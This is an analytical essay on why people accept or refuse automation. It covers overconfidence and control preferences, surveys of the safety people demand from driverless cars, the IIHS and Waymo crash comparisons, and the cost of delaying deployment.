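Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use Claude Sonnet 4.6 to predict which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so participants had to create a substitute measure. Without guidance, the AI tended to build this measure from the same information it then used to make predictions, so its accuracy was high but meaningless. Eleven of the 20 participants submitted work with this flaw.

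Experts in data science delegated less than novices and checked more. People who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid work. Those who trusted the AI more were more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better. The study had only 20 participants, so these findings are suggestions for further research more than firm results. Reluctance to take advice made the national security professionals' forecasts worse, but the data science experts had good reason to be reluctant, because the machine was making a mistake that they were better able to catch.

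People's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how much they delegated during the task. Surveys that ask drivers whether they would use a driverless car may be similarly weak predictors of actual use.

On the evidence so far, the older finding that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves still holds with newer AI. It is less clear whether people still react as harshly to an algorithm's mistakes as they did in 2015, because none of these newer experiments repeated Dietvorst's comparison with a current model. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found a greater willingness to delegate to AI, so any special distrust of machines is at least not universal.

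### Whether correcting self-confidence improves reliance

If overconfidence makes people refuse good machines, showing them how well they really perform should help. The airline experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues partly tested this. People who had not made any forecasts expected to rank 17 of the 50 states perfectly. Those who had seen their own results expected to get about eight, much closer to the true figure of two. But the feedback did not make them significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts. They also expected less of the model, 25 perfect rankings instead of 30, though the gap they expected between the model and themselves was still larger.

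*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested feedback more directly in an experiment with 249 people. Those who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an AI's advice. A tutorial that included examples of the AI's mistakes made people's self-assessments more accurate, and those who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately. But the tutorial may have made reliance worse among those who had underestimated themselves. Ma and colleagues cite other research in which correcting people's self-confidence improved their joint performance with AI.

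Correcting self-confidence can therefore help people who overrate themselves, but it can backfire if they also overrate the machine. Suppose a driver has 4 crashes per million miles but believes she has 2, while a self-driving car has 5 but she believes it has 3. If she doesn't care about control, she will correctly refuse the car, because her two mistakes cancel out. If she then learns only her own crash rate, she will compare 4 with 3 and accept a car that is more dangerous than she is.

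## How safe drivers say a driverless car must be

If overconfidence makes people refuse safer cars, those who rate their own driving highest should demand the most safety from a driverless car. Researchers test this by asking people how safe such a car would have to be before they would ride in it. The lowest level of safety a person would accept is their safety threshold.

Under the delegation rule, a person who believes a car's stated crash rate will accept the car if that rate is below S − K, her estimate of her own crash rate minus her control premium. Her threshold should therefore move by exactly as much as her estimate. If her control premium is 0.5 and she thinks she has 3 crashes per million miles, she will accept any car with fewer than 2.5. If she lowers her estimate to 2, she will accept only a car with fewer than 1.5.

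Shariff and colleagues looked for this link in two surveys and an experiment. In the first survey, 1,745 Americans from a nationally representative panel estimated what percentage of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. They also imagined a ride with Uber or Lyft. Half said how much safer than the average human driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. The other half answered the same question about a human driver whose safety record the company had calculated.

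The median respondent thought that 66 percent of accidents would disappear, which means she believed she had about a third as many as the average driver. These answers can't be right on average. The mean answer was 63 percent, and only 7 percent of respondents rated themselves less than 10 percent safer than average. For everyone else to be as safe as they said, that 7 percent would have to have about ten times the average number of accidents. Uncertainty doesn't explain this, because rational estimates should still average out to the truth.

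Only 11 percent of respondents would ride in a self-driving car that was 10 percent safer than the average driver. The RAND Corporation has estimated that introducing cars at that level of safety would already save many lives.

The second survey asked 896 Americans for percentiles instead. The median respondent rated herself safer than 76 percent of American drivers. Nees found similar results in 2019. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) reports that 81 percent of Nees's 504 participants put themselves above the median for safety, and that the median self-rating was the 74th percentile. When asked how safe a self-driving car should be before it could use public roads, 66 percent of participants wanted it to be safer than they were, and the median participant wanted it to be 8.7 percentile points safer.

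### How closely thresholds follow self-ratings

In both surveys by Shariff and colleagues, people who rated themselves as safer drivers tended to demand safer driverless cars. The table shows how strong this link was after adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity and education. If a person who rates herself below a given level of safety has a 50 percent chance of accepting a ride in a driverless car at that level, each figure is the chance that a similar person who rates herself above it would accept.

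| Level of safety on offer | First survey, driverless car | First survey, human driver | Second survey, driverless car | Second survey, human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19% | 17% | 37% | 12% |
| 75 | 18% | 18% | 35% | 17% |
| 90 | 19% | 12% | 37% | 13% |

In the first survey, the link was about equally strong for driverless cars and human drivers. In the second, which used the better scale, it was much weaker for driverless cars than for human drivers. People seem to have used themselves as the standard mainly when judging another person.

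Even for driverless cars, overconfidence may not explain the link. A cautious person may really drive more safely than most and also demand a safer car. The two questions also used similar sliders from 0 to 100, so anyone who tends to drag sliders to the right would give a high answer to both. That habit should have affected the questions about human drivers just as much, so it can't explain why the link was stronger for human drivers in the second survey. But it could explain much of the weaker link for driverless cars.

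### Telling people about the bias

Shariff and colleagues tried to change people's self-ratings to find out whether those ratings influence thresholds. In May 2018 they recruited 1,925 people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About half first read about the better-than-average effect, with physical attractiveness, teaching ability and safe driving as examples. Everyone then rated their own safety as a percentile and, on the next page, gave a threshold for a ride-hailing car with either a human driver or none.

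Reading about the bias lowered people's average rating of their own safety from 72.5 to 60.6. It also lowered the threshold for human drivers, but the change for driverless cars was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.16). Across both groups, the average threshold was 79 for driverless cars and 68 for human drivers. The thresholds for each group below are rough estimates from the published averages and test statistics.

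| | Own safety | Threshold for a human driver | Threshold for a driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had not read about the bias | 72.5 | 72 | 80 |
| Had read about the bias | 60.6 | 64 | 78 |

The thresholds for human drivers almost fit the rule. People who hadn't read about the bias wanted a driver about as safe as they considered themselves. When self-ratings fell by 12 points, the threshold fell by about 8.

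After people read about the bias, the safety threshold they set for driverless cars fell by only about 2 points. Allowing for chance, the true effect could be anything from a rise of 1 point to a fall of 5, and even a fall of 5 would be less than half of what the rule predicts. People wanted a car about 8 points safer than themselves before the reading and about 17 points safer afterwards. If they had been refusing driverless cars because they thought they drove better, a lower opinion of their own driving should have made them willing to accept a less safe one.

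The experiment by Shariff and colleagues is the best evidence on the question because they randomly chose who would read about the bias. The surveys show that people who rate themselves highly demand safer cars, but the experiment suggests that most of this link is not causal. Shariff and colleagues concede that self-perceptions may not have "a tight causal impact" on what people require of the cars.

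A desire for control doesn't explain the high threshold for driverless cars very well either. A passenger can't control the steering whether a human or a computer is driving the taxi, yet participants demanded about 11 points more from the computer, so something about the machine itself must have bothered them.

The experiment does not rule out some effect of overconfidence. Participants who had read about the bias still rated themselves at about the 61st percentile, so reading about it had removed only about half of their apparent excess over the 50th. If the threshold for driverless cars falls in proportion, removing all of the excess would lower it by about 4 points, still leaving it in the mid-70s. Some participants may also have rated themselves lower out of modesty, without changing their minds. That would make the experiment a weaker test, but it would then be harder to explain why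 they also became less demanding of human drivers.

The experiment's timing may also have affected the result. Two polls by the American Automobile Association found that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 percent in October 2017 to 73 percent in April 2018, after fatal crashes involving Tesla's and Uber's technology. When the experiment ran a month later, fear of the cars may have been strong enough to hide any effect of self-ratings. The experiment would be worth repeating in a city where people see driverless taxis every day.

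### What the numbers on the slider mean

The 11 percent figure may understate how many people would accept a car only slightly safer than a human, because the survey used a confusing scale. Shariff and colleagues suspect that many people in their first survey read "X% more safely than the average human" as a percentile. A respondent who made that mistake and wanted a car just safer than the typical driver would have set the slider a little above 50. The researchers would then have recorded her as wanting a car that eliminated half of all accidents, and counted her among those who would refuse a car 10 percent safer than average.

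The same mistake would make the self-ratings look more inflated than they were. A driver who meant that she was safer than 66 percent of other drivers would seem to claim that she could eliminate 66 percent of accidents. The scale also started at zero, so drivers could not rate themselves as worse than average.

The second survey let people rate themselves below average, but its threshold question mixed different measures of safety. It asked how much safer than the average human a self-driving car would have to be, and gave examples in terms of the lifetime risk of dying in a crash. People then answered on a slider with a percentile of American drivers, but the top end was labelled "Only if it were 100% safe". A car can be safer than every American driver and still crash, so people who chose 100 may have meant different things.

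Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, points out that nobody knows how to turn a percentile into a crash rate. A study that recorded more than 3,500 American drivers over three years found 1,148 crashes, so at least two thirds of the drivers had none. Their crash records could not show who was at the 50th percentile and who was at the 99th. Goodall notes that a car might have to avoid crashing altogether to reach the 99th percentile. Yet most of Nees's participants wanted a car between the 95th and 99th percentiles. They may have wanted a car as safe as the best human driver, whatever they thought of their own driving.

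It is also unclear how to correct a threshold for overconfidence. Goodall imagines a driver who is at the 40th percentile, thinks she is at the 70th and wants a car at the 90th. She might want a car that really is at the 90th percentile, or one 20 points better than she is, which would put it at the 60th. She would give the same answer either way, although the 60th-percentile car would be much easier to build.

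Demanding a car much safer than average may be reasonable, because the average crash rate includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Using the same recordings, Goodall estimates that drivers overall had 2,020 crashes per 100 million miles, counting minor bumps that nobody reported to the police. When drivers were sober, rested, attentive and cautious, the rate was 1,347, a third lower. Someone who always drives like that would be right to turn down a car only 10 percent safer than average.

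Very few people always drive like that. The rate was even lower when a child was in the back seat, at 673 crashes per 100 million miles, or two thirds below the average. Taken literally, the median answer in the first survey was a claim to drive that safely all the time.

People make less extreme demands when the question is asked in other ways. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a December 2024 survey of 1,000 British people that used words instead of percentages. It compared an automated vehicle with a "competent and careful human driver", which was the official British benchmark.

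| Safety of the vehicle compared with a competent and careful driver | Would use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | about 75% |

More than a third would use a vehicle that was only as safe as a careful driver, and more than half would use one that was slightly safer. These figures don't directly contradict the American ones, because a careful driver is safer than an average one, and British attitudes in 2024 may have differed from American attitudes several years earlier. But the jump in willingness between "slightly less safe" and "slightly safer" is hard to reconcile with the idea that small improvements hardly matter to people. In a second British survey, in February 2025, support for introducing the vehicles widely was almost twice as high if they would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10 percent as if they would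 make no difference.

In *Changes in Traffic Jams and Injuries Impact on Acceptability of Automated Vehicles*, Egner showed people randomly chosen effects of replacing human truck drivers with machines, from a 100 percent fall in injuries to a 100 percent rise, and asked how acceptable each was instead of asking for a threshold. The analysis used 330 people recruited through social media adverts. Increasing the reduction in injuries from 0 to 10 percent improved acceptance considerably more than increasing it from 50 to 60 percent. This might be because people judge concrete outcomes more sensibly than they set thresholds. It might also be because most people don't drive trucks, so they had no reason to compare the machine with themselves.

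People may not have had a numerical threshold in mind until a researcher asked for one. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops about automated vehicles in three parts of Britain. Participants described good driving as a set of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, and most knew little about how often people crash. When they discussed particular accidents, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. Someone who reasons this way may set a very high threshold because she thinks good drivers hardly ever crash, even if she doesn't think she drives better than everyone else.

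These answers are also hypothetical. A person who demands a car in the 95th percentile on a questionnaire may still take a driverless taxi when it is raining and the fare is low. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who soon relax, and sometimes come to trust the car too much. In a better test, researchers would give some drivers, chosen at random, an accurate account of their driving, perhaps from the tracking devices that insurers use. They could then offer all the drivers real rides and see whether those who had received the account accepted more of them.

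### More automation for other people

If people are reluctant to use driverless cars because they overrate their own driving, they should be more comfortable with other people using them, because they don't overrate other people's driving. *Acceptance of Automated Vehicles Is Lower for Self than Others* (Agarwal, De Freitas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a nationally representative sample of 580 Americans and repeated the study with another 193. In both samples, people preferred less automation for themselves than for others.

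In the main sample of *We Think We're Better Drivers Than Autonomous Vehicles*, half the participants chose a level of automation for themselves and half chose one for other people, on a scale from zero to five. Those choosing for themselves wanted level two (partial automation) on average, while those choosing for others wanted level three, in which the car also monitors the road. About 77 percent of participants rated themselves as better than automated vehicles.

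A second experiment asked 803 people to rate, from 0 to 100, their preference for riding in fully automated vehicles and for having others ride in them. The average was 40 for themselves and 52 for others. Agarwal and colleagues found that people's higher opinion of themselves explained the difference, while their opinion of the cars' abilities did not.

This design has an advantage over the threshold surveys. General distrust of machines can't easily explain the gap, because the machine is the same whoever rides in it and distrust should lower both ratings equally. But a control premium could explain it. Someone who enjoys driving loses that pleasure when she hands over her own car but loses nothing when a stranger does, and she gains some safety if the stranger was a bad driver. In the original sample, Agarwal and colleagues used mediation analysis, a statistical method, to check whether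 people's ratings of their own driving could account for the gap. This analysis can't show that those self-ratings caused the preferences, because people who like driving may also rate themselves more highly.

The gap is also fairly small. Participants gave full automation only 52 out of 100 even when somebody else would be riding in the car, so overrating themselves can't be the only reason for their reluctance. The 77 percent who thought they were better than automated vehicles weren't necessarily wrong. "Automated vehicles" covers everything from a car that keeps to its lane to a driverless taxi, and a driver could reasonably believe she is better than the first and worse than the second.

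*How Automakers Can Address Resistance to Self-Driving Cars* (Agarwal, De Freitas and Morewedge, 2024), an article for managers, recommends teaching consumers about their biases. The experiment by Shariff and colleagues gives little reason to expect this to work, since teaching people about their overconfidence as drivers barely changed how safe they said the cars must be. The article's other suggestions include stressing the benefits to other people's safety and offering financial incentives, which may be more promising because they could persuade drivers who still think they are better than the car.

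### Doubts about the car

Distrust of the machine fits the results of Shariff's experiment better than overconfidence does. Someone who doubts what she is told about a car's safety may demand a very high level of safety to leave room for error, and a lower opinion of her own driving won't remove that doubt.

*Self-driving vehicles against human drivers: Equal safety is far from enough* (2020) reports four studies in China and South Korea. Participants wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. When the researchers described the two as equally safe, people were less willing to accept the risk of the self-driving vehicle, and their lower trust in it explained the difference. Their stronger negative feelings about the vehicle did not explain that difference, but helped explain why they were less willing to ride in it.

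Americans give similar reasons when pollsters ask directly. In a 2017 Pew poll quoted by Shariff and colleagues, 42 percent of those reluctant to ride in a driverless car mentioned a lack of trust and 30 percent mentioned safety, while only 9 percent said they enjoyed driving. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that 80.6 percent of drivers were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions in fully automated cars. Such polls probably understate the role of overconfidence, because people may not recognise it as one of their reasons, but people have no obvious motive to hide a love of driving.

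People can distrust driverless cars without knowing much about them. Sanbonmatsu, Strayer and colleagues (2018) surveyed 114 people for *Cognitive underpinnings of beliefs and confidence in beliefs about fully automated vehicles* and found the most negative views among those who knew least about the cars. About two thirds were confident in their opinions, yet 42 percent got no more than five of eight true-or-false questions about the cars right, when guessing would produce four on average. People with more general self-confidence were also more certain of their opinions about the cars. So overconfidence in these opinions, as well as in their own driving, may contribute to people's refusal.

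*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (Rafe and Das, 2026) bears less directly on the question. It used a national Pew survey to test whether people who worry about dangerous driving in their area think better of AI as a driver. If people judged AI drivers mainly against human ones, those with the lowest opinion of other drivers should have favoured AI most. Such worries went with a slightly better opinion of AI drivers but also with less enthusiasm for AI in general, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

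Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, analysed a survey from 17 countries about cars that drive themselves in some conditions but can ask the driver to take over. People were more likely to intend to use one if they expected it to be useful and enjoyable and thought others would approve. The analysis did not include how people rated their own driving, so it can't show how much that matters compared with these factors.

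## The crash record of driverless cars, the cost of delay and public opinion

People who doubt that a driverless car is safer than a human driver are mistaken only if the car really is safer. The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. Its July 2026 study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger), compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and people drove about 222 billion.

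Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles, while human drivers had 4.06. That is 68 percent fewer, though allowing for chance the reduction could be from 60 to 75 percent. Waymo's cars also had 81 percent fewer crashes that injured someone.

### How the researchers matched the crashes

Until 2025, federal rules required companies to report almost any contact between a driverless car and something else. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that over half of all crashes, and about a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police.

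The researchers started with 1,692 company reports and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They dropped another 241, mostly because the incident was off public roads, wasn't a crash or happened while a person was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored damage to the expensive sensors because ordinary cars don't have them. They judged 159 crashes reportable, including 79 they were unsure about, and 64 of these involved a Waymo with no human driver.

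The result depends heavily on these judgements. Driverless Waymos were in 372 of the 736 incidents, or 7.4 per million miles, so someone who compared the raw reports with police records would conclude that the cars crash nearly twice as often as human drivers.

But the judgements would have to be badly wrong to overturn the finding. At the human rate, the cars would have had about 203 reportable crashes. They would reach that number only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139, or 45 percent, of the 308 Waymo incidents they left out. The police were involved in 16 percent of all the incidents the researchers dismissed. If that share also holds for driverless Waymos, counting the dismissed incidents that involved the police would still leave the cars with 44 percent fewer crashes than people. Leaving out the doubtful cases would raise the reduction to 88 percent.

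The 81 percent reduction in injury crashes is partly due to empty cars. In 31 of the 64 crashes the Waymo had no passengers, so nobody inside could be hurt. If those crashes had injured people as often as the ones with passengers, the reduction would be roughly three quarters. Putting fewer people at risk is a benefit, as Teoh and colleagues point out, but it is not evidence of how well the car drives.

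Most of the 64 crashes seem to have been other people's fault. The researchers thought the Waymo was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did. They were also hit from behind 40 percent less often, although that difference could be due to chance. Their rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly higher than the human rate, but that rate is based on three crashes.

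### Why the results differ between cities

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |

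Austin looks like an exception only because Waymo had barely started there. At the human crash rate, Waymo's cars would have had 1.9 crashes over the distance they drove in the city, and they had two. With one crash instead of two, their rate would have been about 48 percent below the human rate.

In San Francisco, the comparison is probably unfair to Waymo. Its cars drove mostly within the city, but the figures for human drivers also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. Crash rates tend to be higher in dense parts of a city, so people driving only where Waymo drove would probably have had a crash rate above 2.40.

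The Phoenix comparison may instead overstate Waymo's advantage. Arizona's threshold for a police report is $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so its records should include more minor human crashes. But the threshold doesn't affect injury crashes, and Waymo had 81 percent fewer of those in Phoenix too.

Waymo also drove a larger share of its miles in San Francisco than people did, and a smaller share in Los Angeles, but this makes little difference. Weighting each area's human crash rate by the distance Waymo drove there gives a human rate of 3.84 crashes per million miles instead of 4.06, and Waymo's rate is 67 percent lower than that.

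These findings don't apply to other companies. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable crashes involving driverless cars run by Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023. They couldn't calculate a crash rate because Cruise, unlike Waymo, had not voluntarily published its mileage. They want the federal government to require every company to report its miles by month and place, and whether a human was supervising. They also want a single record for each crash, standard descriptions of damage and injuries, and limits on how much information companies can black out.

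Without these changes, researchers will have to keep reading crash descriptions one at a time, which will become impossible as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion.

### Waymo's own figures

According to a more recent comparison by Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than people would have had over the same distance. They had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or about three instead of the 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo (2026) had reported the same 82 percent reduction in its previous update, which ran through March. In the three months between the updates, the cars drove about as far as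 they had in the whole IIHS study.

The company's percentages agree with the institute's, but its crash rates are more than twice as high. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 and 1.49. Waymo counts even minor injuries to anyone in the crash, whether or not somebody would have called the police. It also raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes and because its cars drive mostly in busier, riskier parts of each city.

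These adjustments are reasonable, but they make a big difference. Without the one for unreported crashes, the 82 percent would fall to about 74 percent. A harsher test compares Waymo's broad count of its own injury crashes with the institute's narrower count of human ones, and Waymo's figure is still 55 percent lower.

Crashes that set off an airbag are better evidence, because whether an airbag went off is less open to judgement. Waymo did not adjust this comparison for unreported human crashes, and the reduction was again 82 percent. In Austin, where the cars have driven 21 million miles, they had 84 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

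All the figures, including the institute's, depend on the mileage that Waymo itself reports. They also come from a few cities with little or no snow, and mostly from streets rather than freeways.

### Drivers who think they are as safe as a Waymo

The median driver in the first survey by Shariff and colleagues thought that 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as she did. Applied to the human rate in the IIHS study, this is a claim to have

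0.34 × 4.06 = 1.38

crashes per million miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28, so a typical driver seems to believe she is about as safe as a Waymo.

If she accepted the institute's figure for the car, she would expect it to save her only 0.1 crashes per million miles, so a control premium slightly above 0.1 would be enough to make her drive herself. But if she is in fact an average driver, she would be giving up a reduction of 2.78, almost 28 times the one she expects. In this case, overconfidence and a mild liking for control would together have nearly all the effects that the original argument attributes to them.

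But the two figures are only roughly comparable. The survey asked what would happen if everybody drove like her. In reality she shares the road with people who don't, and some of them will hit her however well she drives. Suppose that half of an average driver's crashes are other people's fault and that she avoids 66 percent of the rest. Her rate would be

4.06 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.34) = 2.72

which is more than twice Waymo's. Waymo's rate already includes the crashes that other drivers caused. So even if she drives as well as she says, she might be much safer in the car. (This calculation is a little hard on her, since a good driver also avoids some of the crashes that others would have caused.)

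The survey also covered the whole country and let people decide what counted as an accident, while the IIHS rates cover reportable crashes in four urban areas and exclude freeways. Some people may have misread the survey's scale as a percentile, which would make their claim much more modest.

The careful drivers in Goodall's estimates had a third fewer crashes than drivers overall. Reducing the institute's rate for human drivers by a third also gives about 2.7, so even a careful driver would probably have about twice as many crashes as a Waymo on these streets.

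### What delay costs

If people or regulators turn down safer cars, some of the crashes that follow result from the delay. If driverless Waymos had replaced 1 percent of the miles that people drove in the four areas over the study's four years, there would have been roughly 2,700 fewer injury crashes at the measured rates. The cars actually drove about 0.02 percent as far as people did.

That estimate assumes that each driverless mile replaces a human one, but robotaxis also drive empty and people may travel more. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, a Waymo could drive about 3.2 miles for every human mile it replaced before total crashes rose.

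*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, is the best-known attempt to estimate how delaying driverless cars would affect road deaths. It compared allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. The results depended on how many people would die on the roads without the cars, what share of miles the cars would drive each year and how quickly they would improve. Nobody knew these numbers, so Kalra and Groves tried hundreds of combinations.

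Allowing the cars early saved more lives than waiting in nearly all of the combinations over the short term, and in all of them over the long term. In some, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

A simplified example shows why waiting does so badly. Suppose 40,000 people a year would die on the roads, and driverless cars take over a tenth of the miles. Cars that are 10 percent safer would then save

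40,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 400

lives a year, and cars that are 90 percent safer would save 3,600. If the better cars will arrive in ten years under either policy, allowing the worse ones now saves 4,000 lives in the meantime and costs nothing later. The early cars may also help engineers build the better ones sooner.

Waiting can save more lives only if early deployment delays the adoption of better cars. If crashes in the first ten years frightened the public so much that people adopted the better cars two years late, the delay would lead to 7,200 additional deaths, more than early deployment had prevented. The RAND model can't properly account for this risk because its speed of adoption is set in advance and doesn't depend on how people react to crashes.

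Teoh and colleagues describe two crashes that damaged public confidence and helped shut down driverless car programmes. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Allowing cars on the road when they are barely safer than human drivers would probably lead to more such crashes than waiting would, and a single fault can affect an entire fleet.

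Where they operate, Waymo's cars are already more than 75 percent safer than human drivers on injury crashes, by both the institute's count and the company's, although adjusting the institute's figure for empty cars would bring it close to 75 percent. Waymo has therefore largely met the argument for waiting until the cars are much safer. The question Kalra and Groves asked still applies to companies whose cars are only slightly safer than people, or that don't publish their mileage.

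Their model counted deaths, however, and there is less evidence on deaths. The IIHS study found no fatal Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance. Proving that the death rate is low would take far more miles.

The assumption about adoption looks weaker than it did in 2017, because only 11 percent of people in Shariff's first survey would ride in a driverless car that was 10 percent safer than average. A permissive policy can save lives only if people ride in the cars.

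### What people believe about the cars

Public fear hasn't followed the crash record. The American Automobile Association (AAA) has asked drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In early 2017, 78 percent said yes, according to Fortune (2017). By 2021 the share had fallen to 54 percent, Kelley Blue Book reports. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* then reports a rise from 55 percent in 2022 to 68 percent in 2023. FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports 61 percent in January 2025.

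Fewer drivers were afraid of driverless cars in 2021 than in 2025. In 2021, according to the IIHS study, Waymo's cars covered only a third of a million driverless miles. By 2025 they had covered 50 million, with a much lower crash rate than human drivers. Drivers' opinion of their own skill probably did not change enough to explain swings this large.

A more recent American survey, from the polling organisation Pew, asked instead how comfortable people would be riding in a driverless car. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 71 percent of 5,119 adults said in February that they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable.

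None of these questions shows whether people have a low opinion of driverless cars or a high opinion of their own driving. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a survey of 1,112 Americans in May, comes closer to showing this because it asked people to compare a driverless car with both their own driving and an average person's.

| Comparison | Human-driven car is safer | Driverless car is safer | No difference | Not sure |
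|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riding with an average driver or in a driverless car | 65% | 7% | 12% | 15% |
| Riding in a car you drive or in a driverless car | 72% | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| Meeting an average driver or a driverless car at a crosswalk | 61% | 11% | 12% | 15% |

These answers are a serious problem for the argument from overconfidence. The share of people who preferred their own driving to the machine's was only 7 percentage points higher than the share who preferred an average person's. People may well overrate their own driving. But if nearly everyone who trusted an average driver over the machine also trusted themselves over it, as seems likely, then about nine in ten of those who rated their own driving above the machine's would have done so even if they had thought themselves average.

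The answers about the crosswalk are similar, although pedestrians aren't giving up control of a car. Most Americans are wrong about M, the machine's crash rate in the rule for delegating. They think it is higher than the average driver's, but Waymo's is less than a third as high.

Some of this pessimism is defensible, since the poll asked about driverless cars in general, not just Waymo's. But only 15 percent chose "not sure", and 34 percent thought widespread use of the cars would increase deaths and injuries, while 21 percent expected a decrease. When YouGov asked about the disadvantages of a driverless taxi, 59 percent chose technical malfunctions and 53 percent chose difficulty with unexpected situations.

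Living among driverless cars doesn't seem to be enough to correct these beliefs. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where Waymo has driven 67 million miles. Only 9 percent considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest figure for any form of transport in the survey. But about 23 percent rated them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17 percent for Uber and Lyft, and the gap was wider among women. A general dislike of machines would not easily explain this pattern. The researchers add that some residents may trust the car but worry about how other drivers will behave around it.

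British people are even warier. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, published in November 2026, they were the most uncomfortable of the eight nationalities, with 73 percent uneasy about driverless cars. Huseyin's *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows* (2025) reports that 73 percent of British drivers said they would trust their own judgement more than the car's systems. That may partly reflect overconfidence, but Britons also prefer other human drivers to machines. In another YouGov poll, 85 percent said they would choose a taxi with a human driver over a driverless one at the same price and convenience, even though they wouldn't be relying on their own skill in either.

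Safety may not be the main objection. Jervis (2026) reports in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* that British people most fear the loss of jobs. In the American poll, job losses tied with malfunctions as the most commonly cited disadvantage. Someone who avoids driverless taxis to protect taxi drivers' jobs may have accurate beliefs about safety, and better crash figures would give her no reason to change her mind.

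*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed 2024 surveys from 29 countries, in which 57 percent of adults were uncomfortable with riding in a driverless car. Across the questions it examined, more than 93 percent of the variation in attitudes was between people in the same country rather than between countries.

### Whether riding changes minds

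People who have ridden in driverless cars are far more comfortable with them. In the Pew survey, 40 percent of these riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. J.D. Power (2024), a consumer research company, found that 76 percent of people who had ridden in a robotaxi were confident in fully automated cars, compared with 20 percent of people who had not.

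People who were never afraid of driverless cars are more likely to ride in one, so Pew's survey doesn't show that riding reduces fear. Only 5 percent of the adults surveyed had ridden in a driverless car, so a few enthusiasts could produce the whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders. About 7 in every 100 adults are very comfortable with the cars, and 2 of those 7 have ridden in one, compared with 3 of the other 93. Even if riding changed nobody's mind, the results would be the same as long as very comfortable people were about nine times as likely as others to have taken a ride. That is plausible for a new service that operates in only a few cities.

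J.D. Power's survey from the year before asked riders whether the experience had changed their trust in driverless cars. ITS Digest reports that 47 percent gained trust during a ride, while 51 percent kept the high level of trust they already had. Riding therefore seems to change some minds, but these riders were early adopters recalling how they used to feel, and people who choose to get into a driverless car are probably easier to win over than people who refuse.

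In the 2024 survey, 34 percent of people who lived in cities with robotaxis but had not ridden in one were confident in the technology, 14 points more than among non-riders in general. These people had not chosen to ride, so the difference may come from seeing the cars every day. It may also come from the kinds of cities that companies chose. The low ratings in Los Angeles suggest that any effect of seeing the cars is limited.

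Researchers could settle the matter by offering free rides to a random half of a group of non-riders and later asking everyone the same questions. They would have to compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, because looking only at those who accepted would again measure people who were willing to ride.

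## How well people supervise and overrule machines

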